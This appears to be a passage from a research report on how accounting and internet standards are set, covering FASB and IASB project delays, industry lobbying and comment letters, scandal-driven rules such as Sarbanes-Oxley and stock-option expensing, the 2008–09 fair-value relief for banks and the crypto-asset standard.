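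Revenue recognition, or when a company may count a sale, took just as long. US rules had developed industry by industry, and the FASB and the IASB wanted to replace them with one method for all companies. FM magazine's *Historic revenue recognition standard takes big step forward* lists the method's five steps. A company identifies the contract, identifies the separate promises in it, works out the total price, divides the price among the promises, and counts each part as revenue when it keeps that promise.

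In an invented example, a phone company gives a customer a $600 phone at no charge with a two-year contract at $50 a month, or $1,200 in all. The same service without a phone would cost $40 a month, or $960 over two years. Under the old rules, the company would typically have recorded no revenue for the phone and $50 a month for the service. The new method divides the $1,200 in proportion to the separate prices, so the company records about $462 for the phone on the day the customer gets it and about $31 a month for the service. The company collects the same cash but records much more of the revenue early.

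The FASB put revenue recognition on its agenda in 2002. The FASB and the IASB published a discussion paper in 2008, followed by two exposure drafts, and issued the standard in May 2014. The drafting lag was twelve years counting from 2002, but FM magazine's *Revenue recognition effective date gives time for systems changes* dates the project from the 2008 discussion paper.

In early 2013 the boards expected to finish the standard that summer and planned to give companies more than three years to prepare, which they admitted was unusual. They finished almost a year late but kept the same effective date, which left companies less time. In 2015 the FASB postponed the date by a year, roughly restoring the planned preparation time. Listed companies with a calendar financial year began to apply the standard in January 2018, more than 15 years after the project opened.

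The revenue recognition standard worked reasonably well. Accounting Today's *FASB reviews impact of revenue recognition standard* reported that the FASB's staff consulted over 2,200 people and organisations a decade after the standard came out. Investors generally found the information more useful and easier to compare across industries. Most companies reported that their revenue had not changed materially, though they still had to go through their contracts and systems, at significant cost. The FASB was reviewing its own standard, but it did publish the complaints about cost.

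Munter (2023), the SEC's chief accountant, asked the FASB in *Accounting Standard Setting in a Rapidly Evolving Business Environment* to avoid projects on this scale and choose ones narrow enough to finish before the market changes. He also suggested that it could make better use of its Emerging Issues Task Force, which handles narrow questions.

The task force moved quickly, for example, on how to account for the cost of setting up software rented over the internet. It took up the question in 2017, the FASB published a draft in March 2018, and the final rule came out that August. It could move fast because it applied the project stages in the 1998 software rule to these costs without reconsidering those stages.

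| Project | Opened | Final standard | Drafting lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives and hedging | 1986 | 1998 | 12 years |
| Revenue, all industries | 2002 | 2014 | 12 years |
| Cost of software for a company's own use | 2022 | 2025 | 3 years |
| Set-up cost of rented software (task force) | 2017 | 2018 | A little over 1 year |

As one would expect, the broad projects took many times as long as the narrow ones. Four projects are too few to show how much of the difference comes from the difficulty of the subject and how much from the number of people with something to lose.

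### Where the problems come from

Jiang and colleagues recorded why the FASB added projects to its agenda, who had brought it each issue, and what dissenting members wrote. The board most often said it took on a project to reduce differences in practice and inconsistent guidance. Practice can only diverge after companies have started to deal with something new, so a board that waits for divergence will always be late, as the FASB was with software for companies' own use.

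The FASB most often named the SEC, the AICPA and the large audit firms as the sources of its issues. That supports the claim that industry supplies knowledge, at least for auditors, who see the same problem at many clients. But the SEC is a regulator, not part of industry. The ranking also depends on whom the FASB chose to name, and a board would probably rather credit the SEC with an idea than a company that had lobbied for it.

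An issue that is raised may not get onto the agenda. Allen (2014), in *Agenda Setting at the FASB*, compared the board's agenda decisions with the preferences that auditors, companies and investors expressed through its advisory council. From 1982 to 2001, influence was concentrated among the largest audit firms. The pattern changed in 2002, the year of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though her data end in 2006.

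Studies of influence most often use comment letters as evidence because they are easy to count. Kabir's *The IASB standard-setting literature* reviews 75 studies of the international board. Their counts agree that companies send the most letters and investors, for whom the standards are supposedly written, send the fewest. The letters understate investors' part because investors also talk to the board in other ways. Audit firms write the longest letters and make the most comments in each.

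The positions people take in letters often follow their interests. Chircop and Kiosse, in a study included in Kabir's review, looked at a proposal to end a rule that let companies leave some pension losses out of their accounts. Companies with large losses of this kind were more likely to object. Giner and Arce studied letters on paying staff in shares and found that companies relied more on accounting theory as the project went on. They suggested that complaints about economic harm might look self-serving to the board.

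A self-interested comment letter can still be right, and it may contain facts that the board's staff could not get elsewhere. But it is hard to test whether industry's knowledge improves standards, because nobody can see how the same standard would have turned out without that knowledge. The nearest thing to a test is the PCAOB's paragraph .10A, which the board reworded without asking for comments again and later had to soften.

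### Board members' careers

Industry might also influence a board through its members. Allen and Ramanna (2013), in *Towards an Understanding of the Role of Standard Setters in Standard Setting*, collected data on the careers and political affiliations of all 39 FASB members and the 41 SEC commissioners who served between 1973 and 2007.

They then graded these people's proposals for reliability and relevance, two qualities that often conflict. If a company bought an office building for $2 million in 1970 and thinks it is worth $9 million today, the purchase price is more reliable, because anyone can check it against the contract. The estimate is more relevant to an investor, but it depends on the company's judgement.

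The grades came from 908 comment letters that the largest audit firms had sent on 149 exposure drafts. Allen and Ramanna looked for where the auditor first expressed concern in each letter that the draft would make accounts less reliable, on the theory that people raise their biggest concerns early. If the concern first appears at word 200 of a 1,000-word letter, the score is 0.8. If it never appears, the score is zero. They scored relevance the same way.

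When the board had more members from investment banking and fund management, auditors rated its proposals as more relevant and less reliable, partly because these boards more often proposed using market values. Members who had worked in auditing made no detectable difference. Members who had given money to the Democratic Party seemed to favour reliability, but this result disappeared once the researchers took financial careers into account.

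The grades are rough, as at least half of the letters scored zero for each quality. Two experienced research assistants also graded the drafts without knowing the purpose of the study, and their grades correlated only weakly with those from the letters (0.34 for reliability and 0.20 for relevance). Dropping any one board member or commissioner from the data did not change the main results, which is reassuring with so few people.

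Chakravarthy (2014), in *The Ideological Homogenization of the FASB*, offered a different explanation for the move towards market values. In 1985 the FASB finished the main part of its conceptual framework, a statement of the ideas behind its standards. The framework could be read in more than one way, but the board came to read it as defining profit mostly as the change in the value of what a company owns and owes. Chakravarthy argued that the trustees who appoint the board then began to choose people who shared this reading.

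To test the idea, he compared 762 votes by board members on 152 standards with comment letters from the organisations that sponsor the board, such as the AICPA. Members appointed after 1985 dissented less than earlier members had, and their votes were less in line with their sponsors' views and more like one another's. Members cast 149 votes on 22 later standards that involved market values, and all but one of the dissents called for even more use of market values.

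Members moved away from the organisations that had a say in choosing them, which counts against the idea that industry controls the board through appointments. But the first member with a financial-services background joined in 1993, when the newer reading of the framework was also gaining acceptance, so either could have produced the trend. Jiang and colleagues found some link between members' careers and their reasons for dissenting, but concluded that careers could not fully explain members' positions on market values.

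Industry was also divided. People from investment banks and fund management firms pushed the FASB towards market-value accounting, while commercial banks opposed it in the campaign against FAS 133.

### Donations and share prices

Researchers who study political pressure usually start with campaign contributions, and the best-known case is goodwill. Until 2001, some US companies that merged could add their old balance sheets together, a method called pooling. Other buyers had to record what they paid, so a company that paid $100 million for a business with assets worth $40 million after debts recorded the other $60 million as goodwill. In 1999 the FASB proposed to abolish pooling and make companies write off goodwill over no more than 20 years, which in this example would cut profit by at least $3 million a year.

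Companies that liked pooling took their case to Congress. According to *Why Do Politicians Intervene in Accounting Regulation?* (Bischof, Daske and Sextroh, 2018), Karthik Ramanna's 2008 study identified 43 members of Congress who took the companies' side, and found that members' positions were associated with the contributions they received from companies. The FASB abolished pooling in 2001 but dropped the yearly write-off of goodwill, so companies now reduce goodwill only when they estimate that it has lost value. Ramanna saw this as a response to the political pressure, and found more support for the new method among companies with more room for judgement in the estimate.

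This is good evidence that industry changed a standard, but it is less clear whether the change weakened it. A manager who wants to hide a bad takeover can delay the write-down, but investors would not have learned much about the takeover from a fixed charge of $3 million a year either. When the FASB asked for views on its priorities in 2021, investors wanted it to work on other subjects, and it dropped a project on goodwill partly for that reason, as Munter noted.

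Donations can also mislead researchers, because companies give money to politicians who already agree with them. Bischof and colleagues tried to separate ideology from ties to industry by studying the 139 members of the House of Representatives who commented publicly in the argument over market values during the financial crisis. They used past votes to measure ideology and campaign contributions to measure ties to industry.

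In October 2008, when Congress was voting on the bank rescue, the strongest supporters of relaxing market-value rules were, on average, the most conservative members, who saw the change as a way to help banks without a bailout. By the spring of 2009 the rescue had passed, and ties to the financial industry explained much more of which members spoke up for relaxing the rules. The FASB relaxed them that April. A researcher who looked only at October might have concluded that money hardly mattered, while studying only donations would have missed the role of ideology.

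Share prices measure more directly what standards cost companies, or at least what investors expect them to cost. If companies affected by a proposed rule fall 1% on the day it becomes more likely, while similar unaffected companies rise 0.5%, researchers estimate the effect at about minus 1.5%. Khan, Li and colleagues (2014) used this method in *Do the FASB's Standards add Shareholder Value?* to study 21 important standards and 249 dates between 1973 and 2007. The affected companies lost 1.67% on average, and the reaction to 17 of the 21 standards was negative or too small to distinguish from chance.

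The paper is a preliminary draft, and it covers 21 standards that academics had already chosen to study, so controversial ones are probably overrepresented. It also leaves out lenders, employees and other users of accounts. Still, the result is evidence against the view that companies get the standards they want, because if they did, their share prices should not fall when a standard becomes more likely. The result fits better with a board that often imposes rules on unwilling companies, though it could also mean that lobbying had removed the useful parts of a standard and left the paperwork.

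Kabir concluded that no single group had systematically captured the international board's process. The board often changed its proposals after reading the letters, but with a few exceptions it did not give way to undue pressure. Most of the studies he reviewed are qualitative and define undue pressure in different ways, so his conclusion is more a summary of researchers' judgements than a measurement.

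### Commercial stakes and delay: internet standards

The best statistical evidence that industry slows standards comes from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards that computers use to exchange data over the internet. Most of its early members worked for universities and government. As the internet became commercial in the 1990s, the share of participants who worked for private companies rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% in 2001, and standards started to take longer to develop.

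Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, began with a theory of why this might happen. Some delay is useful because waiting may produce a better design, but delay becomes a problem when committee members care whose design is chosen.

In a simplified example, two companies have competing message formats. Each would gain $10 million from a common standard, whichever format the committee picks, and the company whose format wins would save another $4 million by not redesigning its products. Each month of argument costs each company $1 million. The company about to lose would get $10 million by agreeing now. If it thinks it has an even chance of winning next month, it expects $12 million minus the $1 million cost of delay, or $11 million, so it holds out. The company about to win could end the argument by paying the other a little over $1 million. But standards bodies usually discourage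 cash payments, partly for fear of antitrust lawsuits, so the argument continues and both companies lose money.

To test the theory, Simcoe followed 2,601 draft documents that IETF committees considered between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial stakes by the share of each committee's mailing list that came from business addresses. Simply comparing commercial and academic committees would not have proved much, because the commercial ones might have had harder problems.

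One study tried to separate delay caused by commercial disputes from other delay by comparing two kinds of document published by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Besides standards, the IETF publishes informational and experimental papers, which go through the same review, often in the same committee, but are not endorsed as standards. A hard subject or a slow chairman should delay both kinds, while a fight over whose product wins should delay only the standards. On average, standards took 774 days and the other papers 595.

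As the business share of the mailing list rose, standards took longer compared with the other papers, by about 7.8 days for each percentage point. A rise of 30 points, roughly what happened over the period, would add almost eight months. The size of the estimate depends on the method, but it is positive with every method used.

| Comparison | Extra days per percentage point |
|---|---|
| All published documents | 7.8 |
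| Standards and other papers with similar characteristics | 6.8 |
| Documents from the same committee | 5.4 |
| Adjusted for drafts that may have switched from one kind to the other | 12.3 |
| Standards alone, with no comparison | 4.2 |

The delays were also largest for standards close to the applications people use, where companies were launching new products and could be expected to fight over the standards. They were small or absent for the basic protocols that direct traffic, which were mostly settled before the companies arrived.

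The comparison assumes that nobody has a reason to delay an informational paper. That seems plausible, and if it's wrong, the real effect on standards is probably larger. A more serious limit is that Simcoe measured time, not quality. In earlier versions of the study, he found that other documents cited slower standards more often. The slower standards may have been better, or committees may have spent longer on the important ones.

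It is also unclear how far the result applies to accounting. An IETF committee needs a rough consensus, so a determined minority can hold up a standard. The FASB needs only a simple majority, and more than half of the 163 standards it issued between 1973 and 2007 passed with dissenting votes, according to *Saying No in Standard Setting*. A company that wants to stop the FASB has to persuade four of its seven members, or go to the SEC or Congress. The result is more relevant to the European committees working on AI, which also seek consensus.

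Companies' workload can slow the FASB's standard setting. In 2016 the board considered issuing fewer standards and giving companies more help with existing ones, according to Journal of Accountancy's *FASB considers slowdown in standard setting*. The next year, according to the same journal's *FASB adds items to technical agenda*, FASB chairman Russell Golden reassured finance staff that some of the projects under consideration would take many years to complete, and that the rules might take effect one or two years after that.

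Other delays have little to do with industry. The FASB worked on its conceptual framework for five decades. Bloomberg Law attributed the gaps in it partly to the Enron scandal, the financial crisis and the failed attempt to merge US and international rules, which diverted the board's attention.

### What the correlations leave open

Accounting researchers have no comparison group like the IETF's informational papers, so they have much more trouble separating the effect of industry influence from that of a project's difficulty. Suppose simple projects take two years and attract 20 letters, while hard ones take six years and attract 300. The number of letters would predict the delay very well even if the letters had no effect on the board. Researchers can try to adjust for difficulty, but they have to measure it first, and the usual signs of a hard project are that it takes a long time and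 people argue about it.

The samples also contain fewer independent observations than they appear to. Board members serve for years, so the 149 exposure drafts in Allen and Ramanna's study came from a board whose membership changed slowly. In effect, the researchers observed one big shift, the arrival of people from finance, while the financial industry was growing. They acknowledged that they could not tell whether the new members changed the standards or the growth of finance changed both the membership and the standards.

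Much of industry's influence may leave no record. Nobody has to report a private conversation with a board member, and a board that expects strong opposition to a rule may never propose it. A sample of issued standards leaves out those the board decided not to write. So a study could find that lobbying rarely changes proposals even if industry had already determined what the board would propose.

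Even where researchers can show that lobbying changed a standard, they need separate evidence of whether the change made it worse. Audit firms' letters and share prices show what auditors and investors thought at the time, but not whether the standard later prevented the failure it was meant to prevent.

The studies also provide very little evidence about attention lag, which was the longest delay in most of the software cases. Simcoe starts counting when somebody submits a draft, and people can write comment letters only once a board has published something to comment on. If industry's main effect were to keep a subject off the agenda for ten years, almost none of these methods would detect it.

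## Scandal-driven and anticipatory changes compared

If companies can keep a subject off a board's agenda for years, a scandal may put it back on. Many accountants believe that their rules advance this way. They can point to the US securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which followed the Wall Street crash, and to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which followed the collapse of Enron and WorldCom. But people remember scandals that led to laws better than those that didn't. A fair test has to include scandals that were not followed by new rules, as well as rules adopted without a prior scandal.

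### Two centuries of scandals and rules

Hail, Tahoun and Wang (2017), in *Corporate Scandals and Regulation*, collected data on corporate scandals and new rules in 26 countries from 1800 to 2015. They searched histories and newspaper archives, hired research assistants in most of the countries, and asked local experts to check the results. An episode counted as an accounting scandal only if it involved financial reporting that people condemned as legally or morally wrong, hurt outsiders such as shareholders, and caused a public outcry. The final list has 2,244 corporate scandals, 888 of them accounting scandals, and 1,081 new rules, 613 of them on accounting. The rules include laws, accounting standards and voluntary codes.

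Scandals and new rules both became far more common after 1970. The 26 countries together averaged 4.2 scandals and 2.4 new rules a year before 1970, and 33.1 scandals and 14.7 rules a year afterward. Two numbers that both rise over time will look related even if neither affects the other, so the study used a Granger test, which checks whether the history of one helps predict the other.

To test whether scandals help predict new rules, a forecaster first estimates whether a country will adopt a rule next year from its record of new rules over the past three years, because rules tend to come in runs. She then adds its record of scandals over the same three years. If her forecasts improve, scandals help predict new rules. The test is about timing and can't prove cause, just as a shop's April orders of sun cream can help predict hot weather in July without causing it.

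| Predicting | From the past three years' | Chance if there were none | Chance if there was one every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new scandal | Scandals | 16% | 52% |
| A new scandal | Rules | 21% | 35% |
| A new rule | Rules | 15% | 31% |
| A new rule | Scandals | 16% | 22% |

Scandals come before rules, but the effect is modest. Three consecutive years of scandals raise the chance of a new rule by six percentage points, compared with sixteen for three years of rule-making. Rules also come before scandals, and that link is stronger than the one from scandals to rules.

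Hail and colleagues found that accounting scandals predicted new accounting rules only in the simplest version of their test, and the link disappeared once they adjusted for national income and inflation. These results give little support to the claim that accounting rules follow scandals, though people often cite the research as proof of it. For scandals and rules of all kinds, the link appears in the postwar period as a whole, but not before 1945 or in the years since 1970 alone.

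The fading after 1970 may be partly due to the method. The researchers recorded only whether each country had a scandal in a given year, and between 1970 and 2015 Japan had eight years without one and the UK had six. When nearly every year has a scandal, there is little variation left to predict. They also say that regulators may have become quicker to react.

It is harder to explain why rules would come before scandals. Companies may move misconduct to areas that a new rule does not cover, regulators may fail to enforce the rule, or it may backfire. The most benign explanation is that a rule turns an accepted practice into an offence. American companies treated bribes to foreign officials as a cost of doing business until Congress banned them in 1977. The SEC then brought eight cases within ten years and more than 50 within twenty, so a count of scandals would rise because the law was working.

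Hail and colleagues could not separate these explanations. In *Can Regulators Prevent Corporate Scandals?*, a short summary of their work on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they concluded that the results cast doubt on whether regulation serves the public. That conclusion goes further than the data support, because the bribery law would produce the same pattern. The link from scandals to rules is just as ambiguous, because conscientious, captured and ideological regulators might all announce a new rule after a scandal.

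Toms (2019), in *Financial scandals*, gives another reason for caution. He measured how often British newspapers mentioned fraud from 1715 to 2009 and found a long quiet period between about 1940 and 1970, followed by a rebound, with the same pattern in US data. He attributed the rebound mainly to complicated company groups, capital that moved easily between countries, and financial deregulation. If he is right, causes other than the accounting rules drove much of the rise in scandals, and the rules in place beforehand were only partly to blame. He also argued against judging regulation by its quantity alone, because accounting rules can permit as well as restrict.

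Counting rules does not measure how good they are. A count may also miss changes that loosen rules. Hail and colleagues found only 12 clear cases of deregulation and left them out of their main tests. Finding out whether crises produce better or worse standards requires looking at particular changes.

### Stock options, from 1994 to 2004

A stock option gives an employee the right to buy a share later at a fixed price. Under the rule that US companies followed from 1972, the cost of an option was the gap between the share price and the option price on the day of the grant. A company whose shares traded at $50 could therefore give its managers options to buy one million shares at $50 and record no expense.

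But the options have value, because the managers gain if the share price rises and lose nothing if it falls. Suppose they hold the options for five years, the share price typically varies by 30% a year, the interest rate is 4%, and the company pays no dividends. A standard pricing formula then values the options at about $17 each, or $17 million in all.

The FASB opened a project on employee stock options in 1984 and proposed in June 1993 that companies record their value as an expense. It received more than a thousand letters, most of them opposing the plan. Technology companies, which paid many of their staff in options, held a rally in California. In May 1994 the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging the board to drop the plan, and the board did so that December. The standard it issued in 1995, FAS 123, recommended the expense but let companies put the figure in the notes instead,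 and almost all of them did.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001, after hiding debts in partnerships and valuing its own trading contracts generously. Option accounting had not caused the collapse, but many people blamed options for tempting executives to inflate share prices. Coca-Cola and other large companies voluntarily began to record options as an expense in 2002, and the FASB reopened the subject in March 2003. In July 2004 the House of Representatives voted 312 to 111 for a bill to block most of the new rule, but the Senate never voted on it. The FASB issued the revised standard, FAS 123(R), that December.

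The change counts as scandal-driven here because a public failure revived it, though the label is open to dispute. The IASB had announced its own project on paying staff in shares in July 2001, five months before Enron's bankruptcy, and it issued its standard ten months before the FASB did. The FASB would therefore have faced pressure to match it even without Enron. The scandal weakened the opposition, but the FASB had already worked out the main answer by 1993 and still called it the better method when it retreated in 1995.

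FAS 123(R) held up well. The FASB made no major change until 2016, when it simplified parts of the standard. The SEC had postponed its start by six months for companies with a calendar financial year, and before the rule took effect, several hundred companies avoided some of the expense by letting employees exercise old options early.

The new rule did less about backdating, which came to light in 2005 and 2006. Companies had falsely dated their grants to a day when the share price was lower. If the company in the example grants its options when the share price is $50, it might claim that it did so weeks earlier, when the price was $40, and set the option price at $40. Under the 1972 rule, a company that honestly reported the same grant would have recorded an expense of $10 million, and the backdater would have recorded none. Under the 2004 rule, the honest company records about $21.5 million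 and the backdater $13.6 million, so backdating still hides about $8 million of expense. A provision of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act probably did more to stop the practice by making executives report their grants within two business days, which made it hard to claim a much earlier date.

### Standards that outlived their interim label

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002, about five weeks after WorldCom admitted misstating its accounts. In April 2003, the PCAOB adopted the AICPA's auditing standards on an "initial, transitional basis" and promised to review them.

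| Subject of the interim standards | Replacement adopted | Old standards applied until about | Time as "interim" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence and responses to risk | August 2010 | December 2010 | Nearly 8 years |
| Accounting estimates | December 2018 | Late 2020 | Nearly 18 years |
| General duties of the auditor | May 2024 | December 2024 | Nearly 22 years |
| Audit firms' quality control | May 2024 | December 2026 | Nearly 24 years |

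Some have lasted even longer. SAS 99, the AICPA's 2002 standard on fraud, was still among the interim standards when the PCAOB replaced those on general duties in 2024. The profession's own text on fraud thus stayed in place for more than two decades after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

This long survival may not have done much harm. According to the PCAOB's *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024), the new standard reaffirms the old principles, such as scepticism of what managers say, and mostly puts them in clearer language. The proposal drew only 28 comment letters. One of the few concrete changes that came with it cut the deadline for audit files from 45 days to 14, which auditors could have met years before.

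The quality control standards are a worse case. They set out how an audit firm should make sure that all its audits are sound, for instance by training its staff and checking their work. The AICPA wrote them decades ago, according to the SEC's order approving their replacement, QC 1000 (Federal Register, 2024). They remain in force until 15 December 2026 because the PCAOB postponed QC 1000 to that date. In September 2026 the PCAOB eased QC 1000's requirements, letting firms choose the date of their yearly self-evaluation and keep their records for five years instead of seven.

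The board also dropped two disputed requirements: that the largest firms have an outside review of their quality control, and that registered firms design a full system even if they were not auditing any listed company (Ho, *PCAOB Scales Back Quality Control Standard Following Audit Firm Criticism*). The SEC approved the changes on 2 November, six weeks before the standard takes effect (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*).

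A count of rules would include Sarbanes-Oxley as one event in 2002. For auditors, the regulator changed in 2002 and 2003, inspections began soon afterwards, and the slow replacement of the standards is still going on. The crisis gave Congress the votes to create a board, but few people were complaining about the existing standards, so it gave the board no reason to hurry to replace them.

### Was Sarbanes-Oxley badly made?

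*The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance* (Romano, 2005) makes the best-known case against the Act, calling it emergency legislation that Congress rushed through in a media frenzy before an election. A House committee held its first hearing on Enron in December 2001, and the House passed a bill in April 2002, but the Senate acted only after WorldCom failed in July. In June 2002, only 20% of Americans told Gallup that they had much confidence in big business, the lowest figure in over a decade. Business and the accounting profession would normally have argued over the details, but they had little credibility left.

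She criticized four governance requirements: independent audit committees, limits on buying other services from the auditor, a ban on company loans to executives, and personal certification of the accounts by top managers. She argued that existing research suggested these would do investors little good, and that Congress either missed it or ignored it. The House and Senate bills originally required companies only to disclose loans to executives, but two senators turned this into a ban on the Senate floor, without discussion or debate. She did not apply this criticism to the creation of the PCAOB, so citing her against the whole Act stretches her argument.

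Romano also objected that Congress had recycled old ideas that had little to do with Enron. That complaint partly undercuts her charge of haste. Congress had considered separating auditing from consulting in the 1970s, and the SEC had written rules on it in 1999 and 2000, so people had argued over this requirement for 25 years before it won enough votes to pass after Enron. Its opponents had time to make their case, though it could still have been a bad idea.

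Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that the Act was unevenly drafted and had skipped the usual vetting, but thought it had improved how companies ran themselves. He agreed that nobody yet had the data to tell whether some of its provisions were worth their cost. Coates and Srinivasan (2014), in *SOX after Ten Years*, reviewed more than 120 studies and still could not tell. They found that the Act had survived almost intact, apart from one part.

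Since 1977, US law had required listed companies to have adequate internal controls. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 added a report on those controls by management and an opinion on them by the auditor. The PCAOB issued its first standard for these audits in 2004, and they turned out to be slow and very expensive. In 2007 the board replaced it with a less demanding standard, which let auditors concentrate on the biggest risks and rely more on other people's testing.

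The Act's costs are better documented than anything else about it. By one estimate, costs averaged $5.9 million for a Fortune 1000 company in the first year. They fell by 15% to 40% in the second year and by about another 25% after the 2007 changes. Comparing costs before and after 2002 probably exaggerates the burden, because audit fees were already rising and some companies were catching up on controls they should have had since 1977.

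A study by Iliev avoids part of this problem. The SEC had excused companies below $75 million in market value, so he compared companses just above that line with companies just below it, which were otherwise much alike. Audit fees rose 86% for those above the line, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. That is nearly 0.4% of the company's value in one year, on fees alone. The study offers little evidence about large companies, for which the cost was small relative to their size.

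Some of the other harms that critics blamed on the Act began before it. New share listings by small companies dropped in 2001. Investment by US companies had been falling since 1999 or earlier, and in another comparison around the $75 million line, it fell for companies both above and below the line.

The evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act brought benefits is suggestive but not conclusive. Companies' use of accounting estimates to make their profits look better rose from 1987 to 2002 and then declined, though some began changing real business decisions instead, such as cutting research spending to reach a profit target. Auditors uncovered 6% of known frauds before the Act and 24% afterwards. But auditors had also just watched Arthur Andersen, Enron's audit firm, go out of business, and that alone might have made them more careful.

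Coates and Srinivasan describe companies as receptive, but their figures are less positive. In the SEC's large survey of 2008 and 2009, 19% of respondents thought the benefits of the internal-control rules exceeded the costs, and another 20% thought they were about equal. For the following financial year the shares were 26% and 20%, higher in total but still less than half.

Romano's theory predicts that hasty drafting produces bad rules, but the part of the Act that needed the most repair, the internal-control audit, was not a product of haste in Congress. Congress had set it out in a few lines, and the PCAOB supplied the detail after publishing a proposal and taking comments. The rules that Romano attacked have hardly changed. Their survival doesn't show that they are good, because politicians rarely want to be seen repealing an anti-fraud law, but it doesn't support her theory either.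 Repair was also easier than she recognized, because the PCAOB could revise the detail without a new law.

### Relaxing the rules in 2008 and 2009

Standard setters tightened their rules after the scandals of 2001 and 2002, but they loosened them much faster during the financial crisis a few years later. Banks had to carry large amounts of bonds and loans at market value, and market prices had collapsed. The banks argued that these prices reflected panic rather than the payments they would eventually receive.

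European politicians pressed the IASB to let banks move such assets out of the market-value category. The board allowed this on 13 October 2008 by amending IAS 39, its standard on financial instruments. With its trustees' agreement, it skipped the normal steps of publishing an exposure draft and inviting comments. The European Commission adopted the change into EU law two days later.

The amendment also let banks backdate the move to 1 July. Suppose a bank held loans worth €100 million on 1 July and €80 million at the end of September. In late October it could treat them as moved on 1 July, at €100 million, and leave the €20 million loss out of its profit for the quarter. It had to disclose what it had done and what the loss would have been. Deutsche Bank kept more than €800 million of losses out of its third-quarter results in this way and reported a profit.

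The IASB had to clarify the starting dates in November 2008 and close a gap in the rules on derivatives contained in other contracts in March 2009. It abandoned this approach in the standard that replaced IAS 39 for most companies in 2018. A bank can now move assets between accounting categories only if it changes its business model for managing them, and it cannot backdate the move.

At a hearing on 12 March 2009, members of a US House subcommittee told the FASB's chairman that Congress would act if the board did not. The FASB issued proposals five days later, allowed about two weeks for comment, and voted on 2 April, the day after the comment period closed.

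Part of the new guidance helped companies decide when a market had become too thin for its prices to be reliable. The more important part changed how they reported losses on bonds. Suppose a bank paid $100 for a bond that now trades at $60, and it expects the borrower to miss payments worth $10. Previously, if the fall looked lasting, the bank had to deduct the full $40 from profit. Under the 2009 change, a bank that doesn't intend to sell the bond, and probably won't have to, deducts only the $10. It reports the other $30 in other comprehensive income, which is separate from profit. The board, which then had five members, approved this change by three votes to two.

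This change has lasted. When the FASB rewrote its rules on credit losses in 2016, it kept the split between the $10 and the $30 for bonds that a company holds but might sell. A reasonable argument for the split is that readers learn more from two numbers with different causes than from one. But the way the board made the change was damaging, because it had visibly acted three weeks after a threat.

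Banks probably did not need the relief. In a December 2008 study ordered by Congress, the SEC's staff reported that market-value accounting had not played a meaningful part in that year's bank failures, which they attributed mainly to bad loans. The SEC had an interest in defending the FASB's standards, but later events suggest that leaving losses off the balance sheet also has drawbacks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had about $15 billion of losses on bonds that it carried at cost, almost as much as its shareholders' equity. It had disclosed these losses in the notes. The 2009 changes were not to blame, because the rule that kept the losses off the balance sheet dates from 1993.

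### Crypto assets

The dates suggest that the FASB's standard on crypto assets, issued in December 2023, came from requests made in 2021, when prices were high, rather than from the crypto failures of 2022. The board's research project also dated from 2021. The board voted to start the formal project in May 2022, in the same week that the stablecoin TerraUSD collapsed, but it was acting on the earlier requests for a standard. Several crypto lenders failed that summer. The board chose its main rule in October, a month before the exchange FTX went bankrupt.

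The old rule was odd because it classed bitcoin as an intangible asset, like a trademark, which companies could write down but not up. Suppose a company bought $10 million of bitcoin, and the holding fell to $6 million and then rose to $15 million. Under the old rule, the balance sheet would show $6 million until the company sold, whereas under the new one it shows $15 million, and changes in value count in profit as they happen. Tesla adopted the new standard early, which added about $600 million to its profit in the last quarter of 2024.

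The standard would have done little about the failures of 2022. FTX's customers lost money because the exchange had used their deposits, a matter of custody and theft. The balance sheet that started the run on FTX held large amounts of a token that FTX had created, and the standard does not cover tokens issued by a company or its related parties. If the board had been responding to the crisis, it would probably have started with those tokens.

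The project took 19 months from its addition to the technical agenda to the final standard, which is quick for the FASB. It was narrow, and the companies that held bitcoin wanted it. Strategy, a software company that is now the largest corporate holder of bitcoin, had campaigned for the change. The FASB took twelve years to reach a similar answer on derivatives because banks fought the change.

### The cases side by side

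The crypto standard alone would make a poor comparison, so the table adds three anticipatory changes from earlier in the report: the derivatives standard, the PCAOB's 2024 amendments on audit evidence, and QC 1000.

| Change | Time to issue | Early corrections | Cost | Did the failure recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scandal-driven** | | | | |
| Stock options (2004) | 21 months from reopening, 20 years from the first project | Start postponed by six months | Lower reported profit, little cash | No, companies still record the expense |
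| Audits of internal controls (2004) | About 19 months from the Act | Replaced in 2007 | Very high at first, then falling | Partly |
| IASB relief for banks (2008) | About a week | Two within six months | Low for banks, higher for readers | No clear test since |
| FASB relief for banks (2009) | Three weeks from the hearing | None of importance | Low for banks, higher for readers | No clear test since |
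| **Anticipatory** | | | | |
| Derivatives (1998) | 12 years | One postponement, two sets of amendments | High | Partly |
| QC 1000 (2024) | 4½ years from the consultation paper | One postponement, several requirements dropped | Disputed | Too early |
| Audit evidence (2024) | One year from the proposal | One paragraph softened before use | Modest, by the PCAOB's estimate | Too early |
| Crypto assets (2023) | 19 months | None in its first year of use | Low, with larger swings in profit | Too early |

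The "Partly" entries rest on different judgements. Internal controls are marked "Partly" because of Lehman Brothers, which in 2008 recorded short-term borrowing as asset sales to make its debts look smaller. Its auditor accepted this as consistent with US accounting rules, so better controls would not have stopped it. Derivatives are marked "Partly" because of Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae.

The scandal-driven changes were quicker once a board had started or restarted work, but the table overstates how quickly scandals lead to change. The stock option change took 21 months but relied on ten years of earlier work, and a crisis that produced no change would not appear in the table. After the Equity Funding fraud, for example, the profession's inquiry found its standards generally adequate.

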